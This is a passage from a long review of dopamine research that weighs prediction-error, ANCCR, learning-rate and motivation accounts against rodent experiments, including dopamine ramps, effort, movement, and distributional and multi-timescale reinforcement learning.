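| 30 seconds | 6 | 100 | 176 | 100 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 19 | 50 | 94 | 100 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 6 | 11 | 17 | 85 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 19 | 6 | 9 | 90 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 5 | 2 | 3.6 | 215 minutes |

The last column is the number of pairings multiplied by the average time between rewards. The averages leave out three mice that never learned, two in the 60-second group and one in the 30-second group.

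As the time between rewards rose from 30 to 600 seconds, the number of pairings the mice needed to learn fell almost exactly in proportion. The 600-second group received a tenth as many pairings as the 60-second group in the same time, but took no longer to learn. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 pairings in the 60-second group and about 4 in the 600-second group. The proportion no longer held with an hour between trials, when the mice needed 3.6 pairings rather than the predicted 1.3.

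A fixed learning rate cannot produce this result. With a rate of 0.01, a Rescorla-Wagner weight reaches 0.61 after 94 pairings, however long the animal waits between them. If mice begin to lick at that weight, the 600-second group should also have needed 94 pairings, or about 16 hours of training. After nine pairings the weight would be only 0.09, and reaching 0.61 by then would require a learning rate of about 0.1, ten times higher.

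TD learning can partly avoid the problem if it assigns a value to the wait between trials. When rewards come often, waiting is already worth something, so the tone adds less. Burke and colleagues fitted such a model, but the effect was too weak, and the model still took more total time to learn when trials were further apart.

ANCCR predicts the proportion because of the comparison at its core. The animal updates one average only when a reward arrives and the other all the time, and the comparison makes sense only if both averages cover the same stretch of the past. If rewards come ten times less often, each one has to change its average about ten times as much. Burke and colleagues derive the rule

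α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(*T*/d*t*)

Here α is the learning rate at each reward, α₀ is the much smaller rate at which the running average changes in each time step d*t*, and *T* is the time between rewards. With the values that best fitted the mouse data, α is about 0.01 when rewards are 60 seconds apart, 0.11 at 600 seconds and 0.51 at an hour. Since α cannot exceed 1, it also stops being strictly proportional to *T* at very long intervals.

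The 600-second group differed from the 60-second group in other ways, so Burke and colleagues trained further groups to rule these out:

- Eighteen mice had only six pairings a day, 60 seconds apart. They learned no faster per pairing than the ordinary 60-second group, so fewer pairings a day, with less chance to get full or bored, did not explain the result.
- Six mice had the same short sessions and then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. This did not help them either.
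- Six mice waited 600 seconds between pairings but heard a different, unrewarded tone about every minute. They learned as fast as the 600-second group.
- Six mice waited 600 seconds but received two drops of chocolate milk in between. They needed 12 pairings, far fewer than the 27 expected if every treat counted as a reward, but slightly more than the 600-second group. The mice seem to have kept the two rewards mostly apart.

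The most surprising result was that mice needed fewer rewards to learn when some were left out. Ten mice heard the tone at the 60-second spacing but received sugar water only half the time, which doubled the time between rewards. The eight that learned needed 45 rewards, compared with 94 for mice rewarded every time. Both groups had heard the tone about equally often by then, so the unrewarded trials had not slowed learning. In another ten mice, which got a reward after only 10% of tones, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards. The mice licked less when rewards were uncertain, so their behaviour alone would have hidden some of this learning.

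All this is strong evidence against a fixed learning rate, but weaker evidence against prediction errors. When Burke and colleagues gave their TD model a learning rate that grew with the time between rewards, it came much closer to the mice's behaviour. The comparison still favoured ANCCR by about 16 to 1, and the modified model did not match the final size of the dopamine responses. They also object that TD learning provides no reason for such a rate, since it updates its predictions at every moment.

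They also found a problem for TD learning that a different learning rate would not solve. Under TD learning, the burst at the tone and the dip at a missing reward should develop together. In six of the mice rewarded half the time, the burst appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip after about 107. A TD learner could show this gap if it first learned to expect a reward and only later learned when to expect it. But it would then be hard to explain why other experiments found the error moving gradually back through the delay.

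### Extra rewards, with and without a warning

Burke and colleagues varied when rewards came but did not directly compare looking back with looking forward. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in Uchida's laboratory, in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Thirty mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time and never followed odour B. Odour A came on 40% of trials and odour B on 20%, and nothing happened on the rest.

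Six mice continued with this training. Another 11 began to receive water without warning on three-quarters of the trials that had been empty. The remaining mice got the same extra water, but after a third odour, C. In both groups with extra water, odour A now preceded half of all the rewards. An animal that looks back from each reward should therefore weaken the link with odour A equally in both groups.

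The mice that received water without warning licked less after odour A, while those that received it after odour C licked as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply in the eight recorded mice that got water without warning, and less in the five that got water after odour C. ANCCR predicted about the same response in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its parameters, and none reproduced the observed pattern.

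TD learning can explain the difference because the error at odour A depends on the values just before and just after it. Suppose the delay between an odour and the water halves the water's value, and the uncertain wait before a trial halves it again. Ignoring later trials, odour A is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. In the original training, the wait is worth half of 0.4 × 0.375, or 0.075. Unannounced water adds half of 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.15, to the wait's value. Announced water adds only half of 0.4 × 0.375, or 0.075, because the mouse still has to wait after odour C.

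| Training | Value of the wait | Value after odour A | Error at odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Extra water after odour C | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| Extra water without warning | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.15 |

Odour A promises as much water as ever, but it is less of an improvement when water may arrive at any moment anyway.

### Can TD learning fit anything?

This explanation works only if the mouse's state representation includes the wait between trials, and the researchers chose that representation. Jeong and colleagues had already objected that TD learning is unfalsifiable if its defenders can assume any state representation they like.

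The objection is too strong, because most of the representations that Qian and colleagues tried did not work. A model with no states for the wait predicted no change in either group, and one that timed the wait perfectly predicted the same fall in both. A model with increasingly blurred timing could not match both the responses to the odour and the responses to the water. A model with a single state for the whole wait gave the right pattern, but only with such steep discounting that the responses to odours became about a tenth the size of those to unexpected water.

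The representation that worked divides the wait into two states, one in which a trial is still some way off and one in which it is about to start. The mouse cannot see which state it is in, but it grows more confident that a trial is near as time passes. Odour B means that no water will come for at least ten seconds, so the model predicts that the value of waiting will drop and then recover. The 11 mice that received unannounced water did stop licking after odour B and slowly started again. The model also predicts a smaller dopamine response to odour A on trials when a mouse was already licking a lot before the odour. The trend in the eight mice was in this direction but was not conclusive (*p* = 0.057).

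Qian and colleagues still built these states by hand to suit the task, so they also trained small neural networks that received only the odours and the water, and used the TD error to improve their predictions. The networks reproduced the difference between the groups, and their internal activity came to resemble the two states. This answers the objection better because nobody chose the states. But Qian and colleagues consider the networks' learning method biologically implausible, so we still do not know how a mouse would form such a representation.

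Some experiments do not distinguish between the theories. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng, Jeong and colleagues (2024) varied the links between particular cues and particular rewards. ANCCR fits the resulting dopamine recordings, but Qian and colleagues showed that their own models also fit them.

ANCCR's supporters have since added an assumption of their own. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argue that mice partly treat odours A and C as the same kind of cue because both lead to water. If so, water after odour C also helps preserve the memory of odour A, and ANCCR can explain the results. The mice did learn about odour C quickly, which supports this idea. But unless researchers separately measure how far mice treat the two odours as alike, the assumption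 gives ANCCR the same sort of freedom that its supporters criticise in TD learning.

In a new test from the same paper, mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time. The researchers then taught one group to stop responding to tone A by playing it alone without reward. When the rewards returned, these mice responded to it again within a few trials, so they had kept the original memory. A second group heard tone A without reward, mixed with trials on which tone B still brought sugar water. These mice relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did. ANCCR predicts this because only a reward can prompt the animal to check what came before it, and tone A had not come before these rewards.

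Prediction-error theories usually explain a preserved memory by supposing that the animal infers a new situation and stores a separate memory for it. One such model could explain the results of both groups, although the neural networks from Qian and colleagues could not. The researchers therefore gave a third group five days with tone A alone and no reward, then more days with tone B and rewards. If that explanation were right, the memory of tone A should have been safe before the rewards began, yet these mice also relearned it slowly. This is strong evidence that rewards can change memories of absent cues, which a standard TD learner cannot do. But so far, each laboratory's model fits its own experiments best.

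### Dopamine as the size of the step

In the memory experiment, Jeong and colleagues also silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B. The mice then kept their memory of tone A. This suggests that dopamine controls whether a reward changes a memory at all, which is more like setting a learning rate than signalling an error.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, make the learning rate dopamine's main job. In their model, the animal does not have to learn values first. It adjusts its policy directly, according to how well it has just performed. In simplified form,

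change in policy = dopamine × performance error

The performance error is the difference between how quickly the animal collected the reward and how quickly it expected to. Dopamine only determines how much the animal changes in response to this error, so some other signal in the brain has to carry the error itself.

Suppose a mouse has just done worse than expected, with a prediction error of −0.5, and a researcher adds a burst of dopamine. If dopamine carries the error, a burst of 0.7 raises the total to +0.2, and the mouse becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. If dopamine sets the learning rate, the same burst makes the mouse even less likely to repeat it than it would have been without the burst.

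Coddington and colleagues trained nine thirsty mice with a half-second tone, followed by a one-second delay and a drop of sweetened water. The water came whatever the mice did, but they still became faster at collecting it over about 800 trials. They learned to prepare during the delay, for example by licking, and to react sooner when the drop arrived. How quickly a mouse collected one drop was related to how its behaviour changed on the next trial. A simple model that directly learned a policy fitted the mice better than a matched model that learned values.

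The researchers then built a larger neural network model with a dopamine-like signal that combined the start of an action with the sensory evidence of reward. In simulations, the network ended up collecting water more slowly if this signal carried the error, or if the learning rate could not change from trial to trial. A variable learning rate is therefore useful, but that doesn't show that brains evolved to use one.

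Recordings from the nucleus accumbens offer more direct support. The dopamine response to the tone grew with training, but the response to the water did not shrink significantly over the 800 trials. It should have shrunk if the mice had come to predict the water fully. The mice also differed in how strongly dopamine responded to water during the first 100 trials. If those responses were errors that build up value, we might expect mice with larger ones to end with a larger dopamine response to the tone, but Coddington and colleagues found no such relationship. The mice with larger early responses were slower to collect the water at the end of training (*r* = 0.81), and the model showed the same pattern. A high learning rate could explain this, because an animal that changes its behaviour quickly can also settle on a poor habit quickly. The correlation comes from only nine mice and needs repeating.

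Coddington and colleagues also stimulated dopamine neurons in the VTA. They matched the strength to natural responses and timed the stimulation by what the mouse was doing, which avoided the unnaturally long bursts of experiments such as Steinberg's. Several of the effects contradicted value learning and agreed with Coddington's model.

If dopamine only set the learning rate, two of the experiments on turning dopamine neurons on and off would be hard to explain. In blocking, the prediction error is zero, so a higher learning rate makes no difference, yet extra dopamine undid the blocking in Steinberg's rats. Coddington's model might explain this result, since a rat that predicts its sugar water perfectly may still be able to collect it faster. Chang's experiment is harder to explain, because silencing dopamine neurons lowered the rats' expectations, and a learning rate of zero should have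 left them unchanged. The 2026 version of ANCCR deals with such cases by adding that a fall in dopamine below its baseline lowers the animal's estimate of how large the reward was. Dopamine would then carry information about the reward as well as control how much the animal learns from it.

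## Dopamine during approach, effort and movement

An error signal or a learning rate mainly affects an animal's future behaviour, but dopamine also affects its current behaviour. People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons and find it hard to start moving, while stimulant drugs that raise dopamine make animals more active. Dopamine also changes as an animal approaches a reward, in a way that simple TD learning does not predict.

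### A slow rise towards an expected reward

In *Prolonged Dopamine Signalling in Striatum Signals Proximity and Value of Distant Rewards*, Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013) trained nine rats to run through a T-shaped maze for chocolate milk. Halfway along the stem, a tone indicated whether the milk would be on the left or the right. Fine electrodes in the striatum measured dopamine ten times a second. Dopamine usually climbed gradually from the start of the run until the rat reached the end. This surprised the researchers, who had expected mainly short bursts at the first cue or at the milk. The ramps appeared in 75% of sessions in the lower, inner part of the striatum and 42% in the upper, outer part, where dopamine fell during the run in another 22%.

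The dopamine ramp followed the rat's distance from the milk. It reached about the same peak on slow runs as on fast ones, and in a maze with longer arms it rose over the longer distance to nearly the same peak. When a rat paused, dopamine stayed high or dipped slightly. If one end of a maze held more milk, dopamine rose higher as the rat approached that end, and the difference reversed after the researchers swapped the amounts. Running speed is unlikely to explain these patterns. When a rat chose the wrong arm, the ramp was about as high as on correct runs until the rat reached the end, so the ramp seems to reflect what the rat expected.

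But if the rat expects the milk, the TD error should disappear. Suppose a reward of 1 waits at the end of the maze and γ is 0.9. The value is 0.729 three steps away, 0.81 two steps away and 0.9 one step away. Value rises with each step, but the rat has already predicted the rise, so the error at the first of these steps is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. Simple TD learning therefore predicts a dopamine burst when the run begins and no further response during the run.

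### Value, or an error that does not go away

The simplest explanation for dopamine ramps in the striatum is that dopamine there signals value, which should rise as an animal approaches a reward. Howe and colleagues suggested that the ramps keep an animal motivated on its way to a distant goal.

Further support came from rats that poked their noses into a lit port and then chose left or right to earn sugar pellets. The chance of a pellet on each side was 10, 50 or 90% and changed without warning. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose as each event in the trial brought a possible pellet nearer. In all six rats, dopamine followed the value in a reinforcement learning model more closely than the model's TD error.

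This account is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that, in mice moved along a virtual corridor, dopamine neurons responded to jumps in value and not to its level. Dopamine also stayed high when Howe's rats stopped but not when the scene froze for Kim's mice, perhaps because only the rats had chosen to stop. De Jong, Liang and Lammel (2025) are among those who still defend the value account, in *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis*.

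The error theory also predicts ramps if learned value curves upwards steeply enough near the goal. Gershman (2014), in *Dopamine Ramps Are a Consequence of Reward Prediction Errors*, showed that this happens if value depends on the square of the animal's proximity to the goal. For example, if value at four successive places is 1, 4, 9 and 16, the errors between them, ignoring discounting, are 3, 5 and 7, which rise steadily.

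The weakness is that a TD learner should use these errors to correct its values. The error of 7 would raise the value of the third place, the values of the earlier places would then rise too, and the ramp would eventually flatten. For the ramp to persist, something must prevent this learning from removing the errors.

Forgetting could explain why the prediction error keeps rising as an animal approaches a reward, however long the training lasts. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.1 and the learned value of each place fades by 1% between runs. Restoring a value of 0.9 then takes an error of about 0.09 on every run, while restoring a value of 0.5 takes an error of only about 0.05. Places nearer the reward have higher values, so they need larger errors.

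Another explanation is uncertainty about position. An animal that is unsure where it is may average the values of neighbouring places, and this average is too high if value rises more and more steeply towards the reward. If the animal is less sure about the place ahead than about the place it is leaving, it always slightly overvalues the place ahead. What it sees on arrival then corrects the estimate. This explains why ramps are common when animals navigate by sight but rare when they wait after a constant cue. But for this to work, the two values must differ in uncertainty. In the circuit that Campbell and colleagues found, the earlier value is a delayed copy of the later one, so both should be equally uncertain.

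*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* offers evidence that ramps in dopamine neuron activity help animals learn. The activity of VTA neurons ramped up as animals navigated towards a goal, and a prediction error fitted this activity best. The ramps developed with learning, and animals performed better on the trial after a ramp. But the ramps also depended on whether the animal was engaged in the task, so attention might produce both a larger ramp and a better next trial, without the ramp causing the improvement.

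### The same trial at a different pace

Neither account obviously predicts that ramps depend on the time between trials. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports a test of this in Namboodiri's laboratory. Nine mice heard an eight-second tone and received sugar water one second after it ended. In some conditions the pitch changed steadily to show the mouse how close the reward was, and in others it stayed the same. The gap before the next tone averaged either 8 or 55 seconds.

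Dopamine ramped up only when the pitch changed and the gaps were short. The ramps appeared on the first day of this combination and vanished on the first day of the next combination. Nine other mice, which had the short gaps before the long ones, showed the same result. Within the condition that produced ramps, a longer gap before a trial tended to weaken the ramp on that trial. The researchers also had nine mice run down a virtual hallway for sugar water. They again found ramps only with short gaps, but these ramps appeared and vanished more gradually.

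ANCCR, the laboratory's theory, predicted this. When rewards come often, the animal has less reason to look far back for their causes, so its memory traces should fade faster. In the laboratory's simulations, the time constant of the trace was a fifth of the average time between rewards. With rewards 17 seconds apart, a trace falls to 56% of its strength after two seconds and to 10% after eight, so late parts of the tone become much more strongly linked to the reward than early parts. With rewards 64 seconds apart, the figures are 86% and 54%, so the difference between early and late parts is much smaller.

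The other theories can fit these results only by assuming that the gap changes how steeply the animal discounts future reward. Short gaps would have to make discounting steeper if dopamine signals value, or shallower in one version of the error theory, and there is no clear reason to expect either. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to decide between theories, and that ANCCR does not easily explain reports that ramps weaken as animals repeat a navigation task.

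The results are stronger evidence against the idea that ramps provide motivation. In the main comparisons, mice did about as much anticipatory licking during the tone, and ran about as fast just before the reward, whether or not dopamine was ramping.

### A fast estimate that teaches a slow one

Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, explain ramps by combining model-based and model-free learning. In their model, the model-based system quickly estimates how valuable a place is, and this estimate helps to train the stored values of the slower model-free system:

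δ = *r* + γ[*k* × *V*ᴹᴮ(next) + (1 − *k*) × *V*ᵀᴰ(next)] − *V*ᵀᴰ(current)

Here *V*ᴹᴮ is the model-based estimate, *V*ᵀᴰ is the stored value, and *k* determines how much *V*ᴹᴮ contributes. The model-based estimate appears only in the prediction's target. When *k* is 0, the formula becomes the ordinary TD error.

In the maze with values of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9, suppose the model-based system already computes these values correctly but the stored values are only half as large. If *k* is 0.5, the errors at the three places are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.23. They rise towards the reward because the stored values there are further below the correct ones. Once the stored values are correct, the errors are all 0.

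Ramps should therefore fade with long training in a stable environment, and in some experiments they do. But *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* describes ramps in rats that stayed stable over 14 days. Howe and colleagues found no change in ramp size as their rats got better at the task, and the ramps in Namboodiri's laboratory lasted throughout eight days of training with the tone. The model could explain these results if its slow system learns slowly enough. In the simulations, it learns 50 times more slowly than the fast one. The prediction that ramps fade would then be hard to test unless researchers can measure the two learning rates separately.

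Reviewers of Priestley and Akam's paper for the journal eLife proposed a better test, based on how ramps change after a reward. In most of the simulations, a single outcome moves the fast estimate halfway to its new value, so the height of a ramp should depend strongly on whether the previous trial brought a reward. The reviewers also noted that the circuit could push the stored values too high if the model-based estimate simply adds to the dopamine signal. It is unclear whether the model can explain why ramps are usually absent when an animal waits after a constant cue.

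### Wanting and liking

Dopamine could motivate animals without making rewards pleasant. The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it. Berridge and Terry Robinson argued in 1998 that dopamine is responsible for wanting, which they call incentive salience.

Berridge and Robinson's best-known evidence comes from rats whose dopamine they had almost entirely destroyed with a toxin. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved with food in front of them if the researchers had not fed them by tube. The researchers then put small amounts of liquid into the rats' mouths. Normal rats stick out their tongues rhythmically at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and human babies make similar faces. The rats without dopamine reacted as normal rats do, so they apparently still liked sugar although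 they would not go and get it.

This is strong evidence that the reaction to a sweet taste does not require much dopamine. It is weaker evidence about the experience of pleasure, because rats without a working forebrain also make these faces. The faces may reflect how good a taste is for the animal without showing what the animal feels.

Wanting also differs from learning. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, incentive salience means that dopamine changes how strongly an animal expresses values it has already learned. A rat that knows what a lever is worth might press it more when dopamine rises, without learning anything new. Under a pure learning account, the extra dopamine should change only later behaviour. Berridge and Robinson presented wanting as an alternative to the learning account, but the experiments that undid blocking and produced overexpectation make it hard to deny that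 dopamine also affects learning. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025), a review of the evidence on learning and movement, suggests reading their proposal as a claim that dopamine does both.

### Working harder for more

The effects of losing dopamine depend on how much work a reward requires. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* notes that rats with dopamine lesions press a lever almost normally when each pellet takes only a few presses, but press far less when each takes many. The rats can evidently still press, and still want food enough to do a little work for it. *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* adds that rats need normal dopamine transmission in the core of the nucleus accumbens to choose a harder task with a larger reward over an easier task with a smaller one.

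Yael Niv and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the reward an animal misses while it rests. A rat earning six pellets a minute misses one pellet if it rests for ten seconds, while a rat earning one pellet a minute misses only a sixth of a pellet. A rat should therefore work faster when rewards are plentiful, and Niv's group suggested that the slowly changing background level of dopamine signals the average rate of reward.

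The findings from the rats that chose between ports fit this proposal. When pellets came more often, the rats began new trials sooner and their minute-to-minute dopamine levels were higher. People also respond faster when reward rates are higher, and L-DOPA, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, strengthens this relationship.

But dopamine does not always follow the rate of reward. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* describes a task in which animals had to wait before licking and often lost the reward if they licked too early. Periods with more reward had lower background dopamine and later licks. The results of the two tasks are consistent if higher dopamine goes with acting sooner, which earns more pellets at the ports but fewer rewards in the licking task.

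Stimulation at two points in the trial separated dopamine's effects on present and future behaviour. When a rat was not already waiting at the ports, half a second of stimulation as the light came on shortened its median delay before starting from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds. This stimulation made the rats more likely to set off, but it did not make them walk to the port faster or affect which side they chose on the next trial. The same stimulation at the moment of the outcome made them more likely to repeat the choice they had just made, but it did not make them start the next trial sooner.

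This last result is the reverse of the one in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, where stimulation at the outcome sped up the start of the next trial but did not change the next choice. The tasks differed, so the results may both be right. Together they show that dopamine's effects on learning and on motivation can occur separately, even with stimulation at the same point in a trial.

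### Does dopamine control movement?

Some dopamine neurons change their firing just before a mouse starts to walk, even when there is no reward or cue. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* reviews this and other evidence linking dopamine to movement. Stimulating dopamine axons in the upper striatum could make a resting mouse start to walk, but the size and timing of the effect varied a lot between sessions. In another experiment, brief dopamine activity affected how vigorously mice started a movement, but not the vigour of movements already under way. Across many such studies, changing dopamine made an action more or less likely, but did not reliably produce or prevent it.

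Dopamine activity before a movement can still be a prediction error. If a rat decides to press a lever for food, its expected reward rises at the moment of the decision, before it visibly moves. *Tamping Ramping* gives this as one possible explanation of dopamine signals that precede an action. The dopamine would then result from the decision rather than cause it.

Bakhurin and colleagues (2025) argue that the apparent prediction errors are signals about performance. They recorded from dopamine neurons in the VTA of head-fixed mice during conditioning and measured the small forces the mice exerted. Some neurons fired before the mice pushed forwards and others before they pushed backwards. This relationship stayed the same whether or not the mice had learned the task or could predict the reward. Mice move differently when a reward is large, unexpected or missing, so a neuron whose firing varies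 with force could seem to signal prediction errors.

Small movements are a serious problem for recordings that did not measure them, including most of the classic ones. They do not explain as well the results of experiments that changed dopamine and measured the effect later. Steinberg's rats responded more to a light that had been paired with dopamine stimulation, even when tested without stimulation. And some of the mice that Campbell and colleagues trained developed a dopamine response to an odour without any detectable change in their facial movements, although a force sensor might have detected movements that the cameras missed.

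Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, in mice making forelimb movements, changes in striatal dopamine lasting less than a second were neither necessary nor sufficient to set the vigour of a movement in progress. This counts against the idea that dopamine directly controls force, which predicts that its rapid changes should determine how vigorously an animal moves. The result concerns one kind of action, and it does not rule out an effect on whether the mouse starts to move. It is also compatible with the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, since an animal may need a certain background level of dopamine to move normally even if brief changes in dopamine do not control its muscles.

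*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* draws a similar conclusion from the effects of dopamine on cells in the striatum. To affect movement from moment to moment, dopamine must change the cells' activity within a second and the change must be reversible, whereas learning requires a lasting change. The review finds good evidence for lasting changes and much weaker evidence that natural amounts of dopamine have strong rapid effects. In one experiment, stimulating dopamine release helped connections on striatal cells grow only if the dopamine arrived within two seconds after a signal from another neuron, and not if it arrived before the signal.

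This timing rule helps explain how a cell could respond to dopamine as a signal to learn on one occasion and to move on another, a problem Berke (2018) raised in *What does dopamine mean?*. A burst after an action could strengthen the connections that had just been active, while a burst before it might mainly make the animal more likely to begin. But the rule is not enough on its own, because an animal approaching food receives a continuous stream of signals, so the same dopamine can follow one signal and precede the next.

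In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) try to keep prediction errors central to the theory. They argue that a modified error can explain why dopamine ramps up before rewards, responds to sensations and movements, and influences which action an animal selects, but they accept that other findings seem to require a fundamentally different explanation. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, Gershman is willing to drop the error theory altogether if the evidence becomes compelling enough, but does not think it has.

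In a simple reinforcement learning program, an error changes the stored values used to choose later actions, but it does not directly make the program more active. In an animal, dopamine seems to contribute both to learning and to the immediate motivation to act, so a rise in dopamine or a burst of activity after stimulation does not show that the animal has learned anything. Nicolas Tritsch, a neuroscientist at McGill University, told The Transmitter that dopamine in the striatum also fluctuates strongly while mice sit still, which would make it hard for cells to learn about reward from changes in dopamine alone. To establish learning, researchers have to test the animal again once the extra dopamine has gone, as Steinberg and colleagues did the next day.

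## Dopamine signals that carry more than one number

The theories so far mostly treat dopamine as a single quantity, whether they say it signals an error, sets a learning rate or prompts an animal to act. In the textbook model, all dopamine neurons broadcast the same prediction error, so it should hardly matter which ones a researcher records. This was always a simplification, since even in the classic monkey recordings each type of response was missing in 20 to 45% of the neurons. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions also differ in their genetic profiles and firing patterns, and Dudhabhate and Costa point out that many do not seem to signal reward prediction errors at all. Fruit flies also have several types of dopamine neuron.

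Some of these differences may only mean that the brain learns many values at once. Others suggest that animals use dopamine signals to learn things unrelated to value.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Suppose one odour always comes before five drops of water, and another comes before either no drops or ten, with equal chances. The average is five in both cases, so an ordinary TD learner gives the two odours the same value. Distributional reinforcement learning, a method from AI research, preserves the difference by keeping many predictions for each situation, some above the average and some below it. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) report in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that the method can at least double the performance of deep learning systems.

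The learning rule needs only one change, which is to weight good and bad surprises differently. Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, write it with two learning rates, α⁺ and α⁻:

change in *V* = α⁺ × δ if δ is positive, or α⁻ × δ if δ is negative

Two neurons that each compare the reward with their own prediction can settle on different predictions for the uncertain odour. Suppose the first has an α⁺ of 0.08 and an α⁻ of 0.02. After many trials, its prediction settles around 8. Ten drops are then a good surprise of 2, which raises the prediction by 0.08 × 2 = 0.16. No drops are a bad surprise of 8, which lowers it by 0.02 × 8 = 0.16, so the two changes balance. The second neuron has these rates swapped, and its prediction settles around 2.

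| Neuron | α⁺ | α⁻ | Prediction if 5 drops always come | Prediction if 0 or 10 drops come | Error if 5 drops follow the uncertain odour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.08 | 0.02 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 0.02 | 0.08 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The gap between the predictions shows how uncertain the reward is, and with enough neurons the brain could work out the whole range of likely outcomes. The same five drops should make one neuron pause and another fire a burst (last column), which experiments can test.

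Dabney and colleagues found this pattern in recordings from identified dopamine neurons in the VTA of mice. The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. At 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly more than usual and 10 fired significantly less. The amount at which a neuron's response switched from a dip to a burst was correlated between two random halves of the data (*r* = 0.58), so the differences between neurons were not just noise.

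In a second task, odours indicated a 10, 50 or 90% chance of reward. Some neurons responded to the 50% odour almost as they did to the 90% odour, and others almost as they did to the 10% odour. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, whereas chance alone would produce about 3 of either kind.

Neurons might differ in these ways for other reasons, so a third result matters more. If unequal weights produce the optimism, neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises should also switch from a dip to a burst at larger rewards, and they did. Some of the alternative models that Dabney and colleagues tried could produce varied switching points, but other parts of the data contradicted those models.

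Neurons that do not release dopamine show related patterns. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. These neurons also differed in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, recorded from the striatum of thirsty mice and found that its activity reflected both the average reward and its variability. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted the information about variability but not the information about the average.

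The source of the unequal weights is less clear. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows that they could arise from normalisation, a common way for neurons to scale their responses, if its settings vary from cell to cell.

The mice in these experiments also did not choose between safe and risky rewards, so the recordings do not show that animals use this information to decide. One test would be to silence the optimistic neurons. In the table, the average prediction for the uncertain odour would fall from 5 to 3.5, while the reliable odour would keep its value of 5, so the animal should start to avoid risk. Botvinick and colleagues propose that something similar happens in depression. They acknowledge that the most speculative part of their theory is that the illness mainly affects optimistic neurons.

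### Short and long horizons

Ordinary TD learning uses a single discount factor, which sets a single time horizon. But an animal must learn about movements that succeed or fail within a fraction of a second and about hunts that take much longer, and a horizon that suits one would suit the other badly.

Recordings from rats suggest that different parts of the striatum work over different timescales. Researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the upper outer striatum, the upper inner striatum and the nucleus accumbens. Tones signalled whether a sugar pellet would arrive in 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the nucleus accumbens, dopamine rose almost as much for a pellet 0.6 seconds away as for one that came immediately. In the upper outer striatum, even this short delay made the response much smaller. The three regions also differed in how much of the reward history affected their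 response to a pellet. In a task where the chance of a pellet kept changing, only the most recent rewards affected the response in the upper outer striatum, while a longer history affected it in the nucleus accumbens.

A long horizon can make it harder to tell apart cues that predict different chances of reward. The same researchers saw this when tones indicated a 75, 25 or 0% chance of a pellet. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens was slow to differ between the tones. Suppose its horizon covers enough later trials to add three pellets on average. Ignoring discounting, the best and worst tones are then worth 3.75 and 3, which are hard to tell apart. With a horizon of one trial, they are worth 0.75 and 0. Dopamine differed most clearly between the tones in the upper inner striatum, where the horizon was closer to the length of a trial.

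Discounting may not be the only cause of these regional differences. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* proposes that learned values fade at different speeds in different parts of the striatum.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) tested whether single dopamine neurons in the VTA of mice have different time horizons. Each of four odours predicted water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.4 seconds). Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the discount factor varied widely, with a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. The mean is close to the 0.53 that Campbell and colleagues estimated from their circuit.

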